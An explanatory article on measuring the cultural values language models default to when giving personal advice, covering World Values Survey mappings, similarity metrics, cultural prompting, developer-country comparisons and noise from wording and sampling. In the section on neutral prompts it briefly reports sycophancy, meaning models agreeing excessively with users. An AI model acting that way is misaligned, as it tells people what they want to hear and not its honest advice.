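# Whose cultural values language models default to when giving personal advice, and how this is measured

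## Cultural values, value surveys and what a model's default is

People ask chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, for advice about parents, partners, jobs and faith. Such advice depends on values, or views about what should matter most in life, and these differ between societies. Researchers have been trying to find out whose values the advice reflects when the person asking has not said where they come from. To compare models with people, they rely on cross-cultural psychology, a field that has surveyed and compared populations for about half a century.

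Suppose a 19-year-old has an offer to study medicine, which her parents chose and will pay for, but she would rather study graphic design. One sensible adviser might tell her that she is the one who will live with the career, and help her plan a calm conversation with her parents and look for other funding. Another, equally sensible, might tell her to accept the place because her parents have saved for years and the family will one day rely on her income, and suggest that she keep up design on the side. Neither adviser has made a factual error, and both give some weight to her wishes and her parents', but they disagree about which should take priority. They also disagree about whether the decision is hers alone or one she shares with her parents.

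Questions like hers make up a modest share of chatbot use. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind Claude, sampled a million conversations at random from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 38,000 qualified, roughly 6%. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Anthropic counted each conversation only under its most prominent topic, so the medical-school question would probably count as a career question, and the totals would not show that it was also about parents. The 6% depends heavily on the definition, so it does not show a rise from the 2.9% Anthropic found in an earlier, narrower count of "affective" conversations, in which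 people brought emotional or personal needs.

### What psychologists mean by a value

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats values as mental representations of the goals people must pursue to meet bodily needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going. His original theory arranges ten values in a circle, with values that are easy to pursue together next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Self-direction (independent thought and action) is opposite conformity (holding back impulses likely to upset others or break social expectations) and tradition. Schwartz calls this contrast openness to change versus conservation. Another contrast is between pursuing one's own success and power and caring about the welfare of others. In several of his questionnaires, people read short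 portraits, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and rate how much the person described resembles them.

The student's problem is mostly a conflict between openness to change and conservation, but benevolence, which is care for the people close to one, complicates it. Benevolence could be a reason for her to please her parents, but it could equally be a reason for them to let her go.

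According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere feel the conflict between openness to change and conservation. Cultures differ in how people usually rank the two, and a cultural value, in this sense, is a priority common in a population. Ranking also matters for measurement. Schwartz points out that a rating gives a value's absolute importance and a ranking gives its relative importance, and that values connect to what people do through their relative priority. A person or a model can rate both family and freedom as very important without showing which it would put first when the two conflict, but a dilemma forces that choice.

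### The surveys and their dimensions

Researchers usually compare models' values with people's answers to the World Values Survey (WVS), whose national teams have asked samples of the public about family, religion, work and politics since 1981. The standard comparison is Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, maintained by the German social-science archive GESIS, combines this wave with a European sister survey and holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. These answers are becoming dated. Fieldwork ended in May 2017 in the United States and in October 2018 in China, and the next wave, which began in January 2024, was due to run into 2026. National averages also hide many differences within a country, and in India the interviewers worked only in Hindi.

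The gap between two countries on a survey item can depend on whether the analyst counts only strong agreement or all agreement. One item in the World Values Survey (2024) is "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud," and respondents can agree strongly, agree, disagree or strongly disagree. In the raw counts, 78% of Nigerian respondents and 30% of American respondents agreed strongly. When those who chose "agree" are included, the figures are 98% and 80%.

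In King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023), researchers lined up answers from 24 countries on this item and several related ones. Six of the countries are enough to show how untidy the pattern is (the figures are percentages, and weighting moves the American one for parental pride up to 81):

| Country | Adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for parents | Making parents proud is a main goal in life | Independence is especially important in children | Obedience is especially important in children |
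|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 98 | 99 | 14 | 56 |
| China | 98 | 76 | 79 | 6 |
| Nigeria | 94 | 98 | 31 | 58 |
| United States | 40 | 81 | 56 | 21 |
| Sweden | 30 | 57 | 66 | 7 |
| Japan | 26 | 58 | 60 | 3 |

Egypt and Nigeria fit the usual picture of societies that put family first, and Sweden fits the opposite picture, but China fits neither. Nearly everyone in China affirms the duty of care, yet Chinese respondents pick independence as a quality for children far more often than Americans do, and obedience less often. Japan, which popular accounts often group with China, ranks last of the 24 countries on the duty of care. "Family duty" evidently covers several different values, so a model's score on one of them doesn't measure the rest.

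The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey's answers into a chart with two axes, the Inglehart–Welzel map. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values tracks how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. The axis from survival to self-expression values tracks how free individuals are from kinship obligations in planning their lives, which is exactly the student's problem. The ten questions behind the map are less relevant to her. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which placed OpenAI's models on the map, describes the self-expression pole in terms of environmental protection, gender equality and tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. A model could score high on self-expression because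 of its answers about tolerance, so its position would be only indirect evidence about the advice it gives daughters.

Populations that grow richer and better educated drift towards the secular, self-expressive corner of the map. The World Values Survey, which produces the map, calls this an "emancipatory moral progression". Readers who accept that description can regard a model in that corner as ahead of most of humanity, while those who reject it will see the same survey answers as a lean towards some populations and away from others.

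The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede based an older scheme on surveys of IBM employees from around 1970. Its later form scores countries on six dimensions: power distance (how readily people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance, individualism–collectivism, masculinity–femininity, long- or short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. Individualism–collectivism, which runs from putting personal choice first to putting family or group obligation first, bears most on personal advice. Minkov (2017) notes in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* that nobody has fully replicated the model, but he found individualism–collectivism to be robust, using improved measures and a new survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. All these scores describe countries and are a poor guide to any one person in them.

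The GLOBE project surveyed managers in some 60 societies in the 1990s. It is useful here mainly because it groups countries into ten clusters, including Nordic Europe, Confucian Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. A researcher who cannot test every country can test a few from each cluster.

### The WEIRD critique

Work on models' values often uses the label WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used it in *The Weirdest People in the World?* to criticise the behavioural sciences, where psychologists were publishing claims about people in general after testing a narrow group. An earlier analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 found that 96% of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population, and that 68% came from the United States alone. Many were undergraduates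 taking psychology courses.

The narrow samples matter because people vary substantially between societies, and WEIRD subjects are frequently at the extremes. Henrich and colleagues found this when they reviewed comparative studies of perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and other domains. Even susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal, differs between societies.

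The WEIRD label makes a different claim when applied to language models. The review argued against inferring supposedly universal human traits from narrow samples, and it left out personal values because psychologists already expected those to vary. To call a model WEIRD is to claim that its answers resemble those of Western populations, which needs separate evidence. The critique still gives a reason to look for that resemblance, because models learn mostly from English text, and the people who wrote it, like the undergraduates psychologists studied, are not a representative sample of humanity.

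### How a model comes to have a default

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model continues any text it receives in whatever voice that text suggests, devout or secular. In post-training, developers reinforce answers that human raters prefer and, at Anthropic, also answers that accord with a written set of principles called a constitution. The model then answers as one fairly consistent assistant. Whoever deploys it usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. Values can enter through the training text, the raters, the principles or the system prompt.

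A model's default values are the values its answers express when the prompt doesn't specify who the user is or whom the model should imitate. This condition is hard to arrange in a test. Tao and colleagues began their questions by telling the model that it was "an average human being", or something similar, and treated its answers as the default. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the option that "best represents your view". These wordings may not produce the same answer, because the first invites a guess about people in general and the second asks the model to report its own view.

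Real requests for advice are even less neutral. A question about an arranged marriage, for example, narrows down who is likely to be asking. Users also argue, and if the model agrees with them too readily, its answer may reflect their values rather than its default. Anthropic found this excessive agreement, called sycophancy, in 9% of guidance conversations in its 2026 sample, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

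### Knowledge, stated values and recommendations

A researcher could try to find out where a model stands on the student's problem in three ways. She could ask it what share of Nigerians believe that adult children must care for their parents, which tests its knowledge of a culture (the right answer is about 94%). She could ask whether it agrees that making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. This produces a stated value, though an odd one, since a model has no parents and might reasonably decline to answer. Or she could send it the student's message and read the advice. This produces a recommendation, the only one of these results the student would see.

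A model's default answers can differ widely from what it knows about a culture. Tao and colleagues placed the default answers of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the Inglehart–Welzel map and found them 4.10 units from Jordan, farther than from any other country. When they told the model to answer as an average person born and living in Jordan, the distance fell to 0.36, so the default cannot have been so far off simply because the model didn't know about Jordan. But the same instruction for Finland raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43, possibly because the model exaggerated Finnish values, so the Jordanian result doesn't prove that the model knew other countries equally well.

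A model's stated values also may not match its recommendations, so the link has to be tested. People's answers to the WVS correlate with some of what they do, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a model's answers. Pourdavood wrote a request for advice to match each of 55 WVS items and gave Claude both. One item asks respondents to rate how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 to 10. The matching request comes from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come out. The parent's wife wants to support him fully, but the parent's own parents want him told that it is wrong. Claude answered the survey item with 10 on every run, but that rating doesn't show how it would advise the parent to deal with the grandparents.

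A model can also decline to state a value and still give advice that expresses it. When Pourdavood sent Claude only the survey questions, with no system prompt, it refused 44% of the time, often on the grounds that it had no personal beliefs. It refused none of the 715 requests for advice, and an LLM judge (a language model used to score another model's text) could place every answer on the survey scale.

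Recommendations are harder to interpret because they mix values with facts. A model that advises a student in Dhaka to be more cautious than one in Stockholm may be giving her parents' wishes more weight, or it may be giving them the same weight but considering what would happen to her if her family stopped paying. A score for which way the advice leans would be the same in both cases.

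## Placing a model on the World Values Survey map

Survey questions are less prone to this confusion because they ask about a value directly and allow only a few answers. Tens of thousands of people have also already answered them. Researchers who study default values have therefore mostly tested models with survey questions.

### From a question to a number

The researcher first chooses which survey items to use. Tao and colleagues used only the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. Three of them concern the respondent's own life: how happy they are, whether they have signed a petition or might sign one, and how proud they are of their nationality. The others ask whether most people can be trusted, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, how important God is, how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are, which goals the country should put first, and which qualities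 children should learn at home. By contrast, *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) kept 262 variables from the WVS. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) kept 144 of 259 questions, leaving out those that require actual experience or have an objective answer.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) supports pruning the list because some WVS questions measure respondents' experiences more than their values, and some barely distinguish one country from another. The ten map items do distinguish countries, but some still depend on the respondent's experiences. A model has never signed a petition and has no nationality to be proud of, so its answers to those items can only describe an imagined person.

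The researcher then gives the model each item with a fixed set of answers. For the happiness item, Tao and colleagues supplied a scale from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy) and told the model to reply with only a number. They revised the instructions for each item until the models reliably returned only an answer. Most answers are already numbers, and the researcher uses the WVS's published rules to convert the answers on national goals and children's qualities.

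One answer per item is not enough, because a model's answers are partly random and can change with small differences in a question's wording. Tao and colleagues removed nearly all the randomness by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls it, to zero. They varied the description of the respondent ten times, from "an average human being" to "a world citizen". Atari and colleagues asked each question 1,000 times to get a sample about as large as a country's. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with individual respondents to the European Social Survey, repeats each question 20 times. It uses no system prompt, which is closer to a true default.

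Liu and colleagues had the model write out a percentage for each answer option because earlier research had found this more accurate than sampling answers or reading the model's internal probabilities. But in that research, accuracy meant matching the answers of human groups. A model that writes "31% would agree strongly" may be predicting what some population thinks, and a good prediction is weak evidence of the model's own leanings.

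### Projection onto the map

To draw the map, Tao and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the answers of 393,536 people surveyed between 2005 and 2022. This method finds the weighted sums of items on which respondents differ most. The first sum became the axis from survival to self-expression values, and the second became the axis from traditional to secular-rational values. Only people's answers determine the weights, so adding a model does not change the shape of the map.

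To place a model, the researcher takes its answer $r_j$ to item $j$, subtracts the human average $\mu_j$ and divides by the human standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$z_j = \frac{r_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The weights $w$ from the human analysis turn the ten standardised answers into two scores:

$$PC_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_{j1} z_j \qquad PC_2 = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_{j2} z_j$$

A published rescaling then turns the scores into map coordinates:

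$$x = 1.81 \cdot PC_1 + 0.38 \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot PC_2 - 0.01$$

A higher $x$ means more self-expression and a higher $y$ means more secular values. The gap between model $m$ and country $c$ is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d_{mc} = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

A country's position is the average of its residents' scores, and a model's is the average of its scores across the ten wordings. Tao and colleagues placed 107 countries and territories. They dropped Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten survey questions, so the map has gaps in a region where the models fit badly.

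The two components account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model can share a country's position on the map and still differ from it in many other ways. A country's position is also an average over people who disagree. If half a population rates abortion at 1 and the other half at 10, the country's average is 5.5, while a model that answers 10 every time averages 10, the most extreme value possible. Models can fall outside the range of all countries just because they answer more uniformly than any population does.

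### Comparing whole distributions

Another method keeps the disagreement within each country. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 multiple-choice questions together with the answers people gave in each country. They took 353 of the questions from Wave 7 of the WVS and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. For each question $q$ they compared the share of a country's respondents who chose each option, $P_c(q)$, with the probability the model gave each option, $P_m(q)$. A model's similarity to a country is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two, averaged over all $n$ questions:

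$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^{n} \left[ 1 - JS\big(P_m(q), P_c(q)\big) \right]$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far two distributions $P$ and $Q$ lie from their midpoint, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$JS(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

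Suppose an item states that parents should have the final word on their daughter's career. One model and two invented countries answer as follows:

| | Agree | It depends | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Country A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Country B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The midpoint between the model and country A is (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The model's sum is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.7) = −0.100 + 0.154 = 0.054. The middle option adds nothing because its share is 0.1 for both the model and the country. Country A's sum is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.7) = 0.175 − 0.133 = 0.042. The average of the two sums is 0.048 and its square root is 0.22, so the similarity is 0.78. For country B, the midpoint is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), the sums are 0.342 and 0.301, the distance is 0.57 and the similarity is 0.43, so the model is closer to country A on this item.

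The same example illustrates two quirks of the measure. It penalizes a model for answering consistently when a country's people are divided. If the model answered "disagree" every time, its similarity to country A would fall from 0.78 to 0.51, although "disagree" is the majority view there. The measure also ignores the order of the options. If the 70% of people in country B who agree swapped answers with the 10% who chose "it depends", the similarity would still be 0.43, even though the country's answers would be closer to the model's.

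Liu and colleagues account for the order of the answers by using the Wasserstein distance, which is the number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. They divide this distance by its largest possible value and subtract the result from one, which gives 0.80 for country A, 0.40 for country B and 0.70 for the altered country B.

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested one of the company's chat models. Its default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ greatly from those people's answers. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

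They also asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. Its answers then became most similar to that country's, though they were sometimes caricatures. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When asked how a Russian would respond, it gave that answer a probability of 73.9%. In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose it, as did about as many Americans. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the model's answers most similar to those of speakers of that language.

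### The first comparisons

Atari and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations. When they grouped GPT and the nations by their responses on 262 survey variables, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

The researchers then calculated, for each nation, how closely GPT's answers tracked its people's average answers across all the variables. Across the 49 nations for which they also had a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers were less similar to those of more distant nations (a correlation of −0.70). Similarity correlated even more strongly with how developed a nation was (0.85 for both the UN's Human Development Index and income per head). It would therefore be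 at least as accurate to say that GPT's answers lean toward those of rich countries as to say that they lean toward American ones.

The same research also found that GPT was an outlier, though this result is repeated less often. GPT fell among Western countries on the two components that explained most of the variation, but on the third and fourth it was unlike any of the countries studied. Calling a country GPT's nearest neighbour means only that GPT differed from it least, which is a weaker claim than saying GPT had American values.

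Atari and colleagues also found a Western lean in a test outside the survey. They gave GPT sets of three words, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and asked which two were most closely related. People in Western countries are more likely than people elsewhere to pair words by category, such as hair and beard, rather than by use, such as hair and shampoo. GPT's pairings were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

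In a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the map to see whether the lean had changed from one model to the next. The models ranged from GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-4o, released in 2024. All five fell on the self-expression side, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden (a distance of 0.24), GPT-4 to Australia (0.86) and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands (0.21). Like GPT-4o, all three were farthest from Jordan. The models were more scattered on the axis from traditional to secular values and showed no trend over time.

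They then gave each model a persona prompt for every country, like the one that told GPT-4o to answer as a Jordanian, and checked whether the model's answers moved closer to those of that country's people. They call this cultural prompting.

| Model | Average distance by default | Average distance with cultural prompting | Countries for which the distance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
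| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Researchers often cite this result as an improvement for 71 to 81% of countries, the range for the three newest models. That percentage is a poor guide to how much the prompt helps, because it counts any reduction in distance, however small. GPT-3's percentage is almost as high as GPT-4-turbo's, yet its average distance fell by only 0.28. The average distance is more informative. The prompt reduced it by 35 to 39% for the three newest models, and GPT-4o's remaining distance was about as large as the gap between its default position and Uruguay.

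The prompt also increased the distance for a sizeable minority of countries. Most of the worst cases were rich European countries that GPT-4o had resembled without the prompt, such as Finland and Switzerland (where the distance rose from 0.45 to 2.48). Taiwan was another, although the default was already a poor fit there (the distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94). The prompt can therefore worsen poor matches as well as those that happened to be good.

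### Does it matter where the developer is?

The early evidence came almost entirely from American models, so it couldn't show whether language models in general had this lean or only those built by these companies. Chinese models were the obvious test, since China's government requires models to reflect "socialist core values" and its companies now build some of the strongest models.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison. It tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones on the 19 WVS items that ask how justifiable an action is, from divorce to terrorism. Each model answered 20 times, in English and in Chinese. The human answers came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. Because some people give high ratings to everything, the researchers standardised each person's and each model's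 ratings. They then used cosine similarity to compare the models' patterns of ratings with the human ones. A score of 1 means two patterns have the same shape, and −1 means they are opposite.

The models' answers resembled those of Americans more than those of Chinese people by about 0.30 on this scale. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese-built models than for American ones. All 20 models also answered more like Americans on a second questionnaire, which covered moral foundations such as care, loyalty and authority. On that questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference.

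The lean came mainly from a few of the 19 items. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and rated beating children and claiming benefits without being entitled to them as less justifiable. The Chinese-built models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American ones did. Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, refused to answer some items every time, so the WVS result without a persona is based on 15 models. None of the 19 items covers what people owe their parents.

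Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with a much broader set of items. They tested eight models, among them GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1's answers were most similar to those of the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and least similar to those of Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). The scores for China itself, from questions in English with no persona, make the clearest comparison:

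| Model | Developer's country | Similarity to Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.835 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 0.827 |
| Llama 3 70B | United States | 0.824 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 0.815 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.795 |

The last column does not distinguish these models by country. The scores for other countries need more caution because some populations are easier to resemble. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia scored high with DeepSeek-R1, but Liu and colleagues found that the average of all human answers resembled those countries even more closely. People there answer much like the world average, so any set of answers near that average will score well. Measured against that benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as expected, closer than expected to some other developed countries, and less close than expected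 to most of the rest.

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared a Polish model, Bielik, with an American and a Chinese one. They gave the models 63 personas that combined country, sex, age and education, and measured how badly the answers fitted those of the corresponding WVS groups, so the study did not test defaults. None of the three did best on its own country. The worst fit of all was between Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Chinese respondents. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and weak role-playing may partly explain this.

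Results from a different questionnaire are less consistent. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used Hofstede's survey to score eight models on his six dimensions. Five were closest to the United States, with DeepSeek-V3.1 the closest of all, and the two DeepSeek models were farther from China than from any other country in the test. But the test included only six countries, so a model that most resembled Sweden would have been matched to a different country. GPT-4, which Tao and colleagues had placed nearest to Australia, was nearest to Iran. Hofstede's questions are largely about work, and the country a model most resembles evidently depends on the questionnaire.

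On the Inglehart–Welzel map, models from the same company can be farther apart than models from different countries. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure with twelve models. All ten that they could place fell in the self-expression half. Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, was at (3.28, 0.53), about half a unit from GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18). Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were at (1.81, 3.96) and (3.38, −0.60), nearly five units apart, although changing only the tone of the prompt could move some models by as much as 2.4 units.

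*The Economist* has drawn a similar map with newer models. According to a summary by the investor Tunguz, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are very close together on it, while DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash are at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular values.

There is hardly any evidence on models from the Gulf. Nguyen and Ahmad included AceGPT-7B, a small Saudi-Chinese model built for Arabic, but could not place it on the map. Placement requires answers to all ten items, and the model always refused to answer the one about national pride.

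Some studies do find that Chinese models differ from Western ones, though they use other methods. An audit by Kan, He and colleagues, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (2026), found that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese ones favoured harmony. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scores models on Hofstede's dimensions from their responses to debate statements instead of survey items. Qwen matched Chinese values on every dimension, while DeepSeek resembled the American models in its low acceptance of unequal power. That study tested the Chinese models in Chinese and the American ones in English, so the difference could come from either the developer or the language.

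PsyPost reports that De Bie and colleagues also found ideological differences among models from each country. Google's Gemini favoured progressive values, while xAI's Grok tended towards conservative nationalism. Together with the spread on the maps, this suggests that the specific model is a better guide to default values than the country where its developer is based. On the WVS items, having a Chinese developer has so far made little difference to a model's default. Haslett and colleagues suspect this is because much of the available training text is in English, the training methods began in the United States, and perhaps new models are trained on the output of American ones. They cannot check, because the companies do not publish their training data.

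## How much of a survey score is noise, wording or refusal

Each of these placements depends on individual answers, such as an 8 out of 10 for how justifiable homosexuality is. A person who gives that answer would probably give a similar one next week, or to an interviewer who phrased the question slightly differently. Researchers can't assume the same of a model, and some models won't answer at all.

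### Asking the same question again

A model gives each possible next word or number a probability and usually picks one partly at random. If "7" has a probability of 0.6 and "8" has 0.4, it will answer 7 about six times in ten. At temperature zero, which Tao and colleagues used, it picks the most likely option and should answer 7 every time. But identical prompts to a commercial model can still get different replies, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. For short answers the problem is minor. In *GYROval* (2026), Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues gave twenty models 224 short scenarios with two options each, and repeated every scenario at least 30 times at temperature zero. The least consistent model was consistent on 91.7% of runs, and the median was about 99.5%.

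Temperature zero also discards information, because a researcher who records only the 7 never learns that 8 was nearly as likely. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured the effect with 143 WVS questions and four small models. His main measure was the mean squared difference between a model's answers and a country's average answers, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians are 0.069 apart. A model from the French company Mistral, which reasoned before each answer, was 0.022 from Americans when Libovický averaged many sampled answers, but 0.188 away when he took only the likeliest answers. The first result puts the model as close to Americans as other Western populations are, while the second puts it nearly three times as far from them as Germans are from Iranians. The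 measure took about 100 samples to stabilize, and most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

Noise can make a model seem closer to a country's values than it is, because averaging varied answers pulls the model towards the middle of the scale, where many national averages also lie. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found an extreme case when they gave 43 models a US census survey. Once they shuffled the answer options, the models' answers were close to random, so the models seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

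### Changing the wording

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to separate chance from wording for the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. For each of their twelve models, they first sent every item ten times with the same introduction but different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices). The standard deviation of the answers is $\sigma_{seed}$. They then sent every item with 30 different introductions, and the standard deviation of those answers is $\sigma_{prompt}$. The introductions combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The combative ones told the model to answer "directly and decisively", for example. The noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) divides the total noise by $\sigma_{culture}$, the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the item:

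$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{seed} + \sigma_{prompt}}{\sigma_{culture}}$$

Suppose a model's answers to one item have a standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds and 0.9 across introductions, and the average answers of different models have a standard deviation of 1.0. Adding the first two and dividing by the third gives a ratio of 1.3, so the noise is larger than the differences the item is supposed to detect. Adding is the cautious method, but if the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual one is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives √(0.16 + 0.81), or about 0.98, and the model just passes. The second method lowers the ratio by at most a factor of √2, so a model whose ratio is above about 1.41 by the first method fails by both.

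Refusals left three of the 120 pairs of model and item without a ratio. Of the other 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1 and 14 had one above 2. The highest was 5.56, for the Arabic model AceGPT-7B on abortion. The models differed widely:

| Model | Median ratio | Items with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
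| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out any item with a ratio above 1 when interpreting a model's position. The map needs all ten items, so under this rule only Qwen2.5-3B could be placed on it. Its steadiness doesn't make its position believable, because a model can give the same odd answers every time, and Qwen2.5-3B sits far above most of the other models on the secular axis.

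$\sigma_{culture}$ is a misleading name, because the quantity is the spread between models, not between countries. Suppose every model rates homosexuality at 9 or 10, and noise moves each answer by half a point. The ratio will be high because the models barely differ, even though they are all far from a country that averages 3. A high ratio means that a researcher can't tell the models apart on that item, but they may still all lean the same way, as the ten models on Nguyen and Ahmad's map did.

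A low ratio can hide instability too. The homosexuality item has a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B gave it a 10 whenever they answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer all ten times to an identical prompt, but a different answer with 25 of the 29 other introductions. The ten identical answers mean little, because Anthropic doesn't let users set a seed and the researchers ran the model at deterministic settings. But even a model that is consistent on repeated prompts could behave this way, because repeating a prompt doesn't change the probability of each answer. If 8 has a probability of 0.41 and 7 has 0.40, the model will answer 8 every time at temperature zero. Changing "average" to "typical" might swap those probabilities, and the model would then answer 7 every time.

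The 25 changed answers were less dramatic than Nguyen and Ahmad's term "sign flips" suggests, since any different number counted and the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports a similar pattern across the WVS. Eight versions of the prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of the questions, but for 95.5% of them more than half the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. Some of Nguyen and Ahmad's introductions also arguably change the question. A model might interpret "an average human being" as a request to estimate world opinion, and interpret a request for its "true answer" differently. $\sigma_{prompt}$ includes any resulting difference as noise.

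Small changes on ten items can add up to a large move on the map. Changing only the tone moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11 units but Mistral-7B by 2.41, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from all countries in Tao and colleagues' study. The friendly and combative tones both tended to move models towards the self-expressive, secular corner, so averaging over several tones would not cancel the effect.

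### Option order and answer letters

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) found that every model tested on World Values Survey questions favoured whichever option came last. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale changed the average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

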